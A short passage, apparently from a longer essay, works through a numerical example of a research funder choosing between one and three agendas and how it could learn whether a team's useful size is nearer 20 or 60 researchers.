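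Finding out would help the funder a good deal. A funder that knew the number would choose three agendas if it was 20 and one if it was 60, for an average chance of 0.53. Even if learning it took a tenth of the budget, leaving 54 researchers, the average would be 0.52. The funder could begin by asking each team what it would do with five more people and with twenty more, then compare small and large groups that already work on the same agenda. The answers would be rough, and teams have a reason to exaggerate, but in this example the funder only has to learn whether the number is closer to 20 or to 60.
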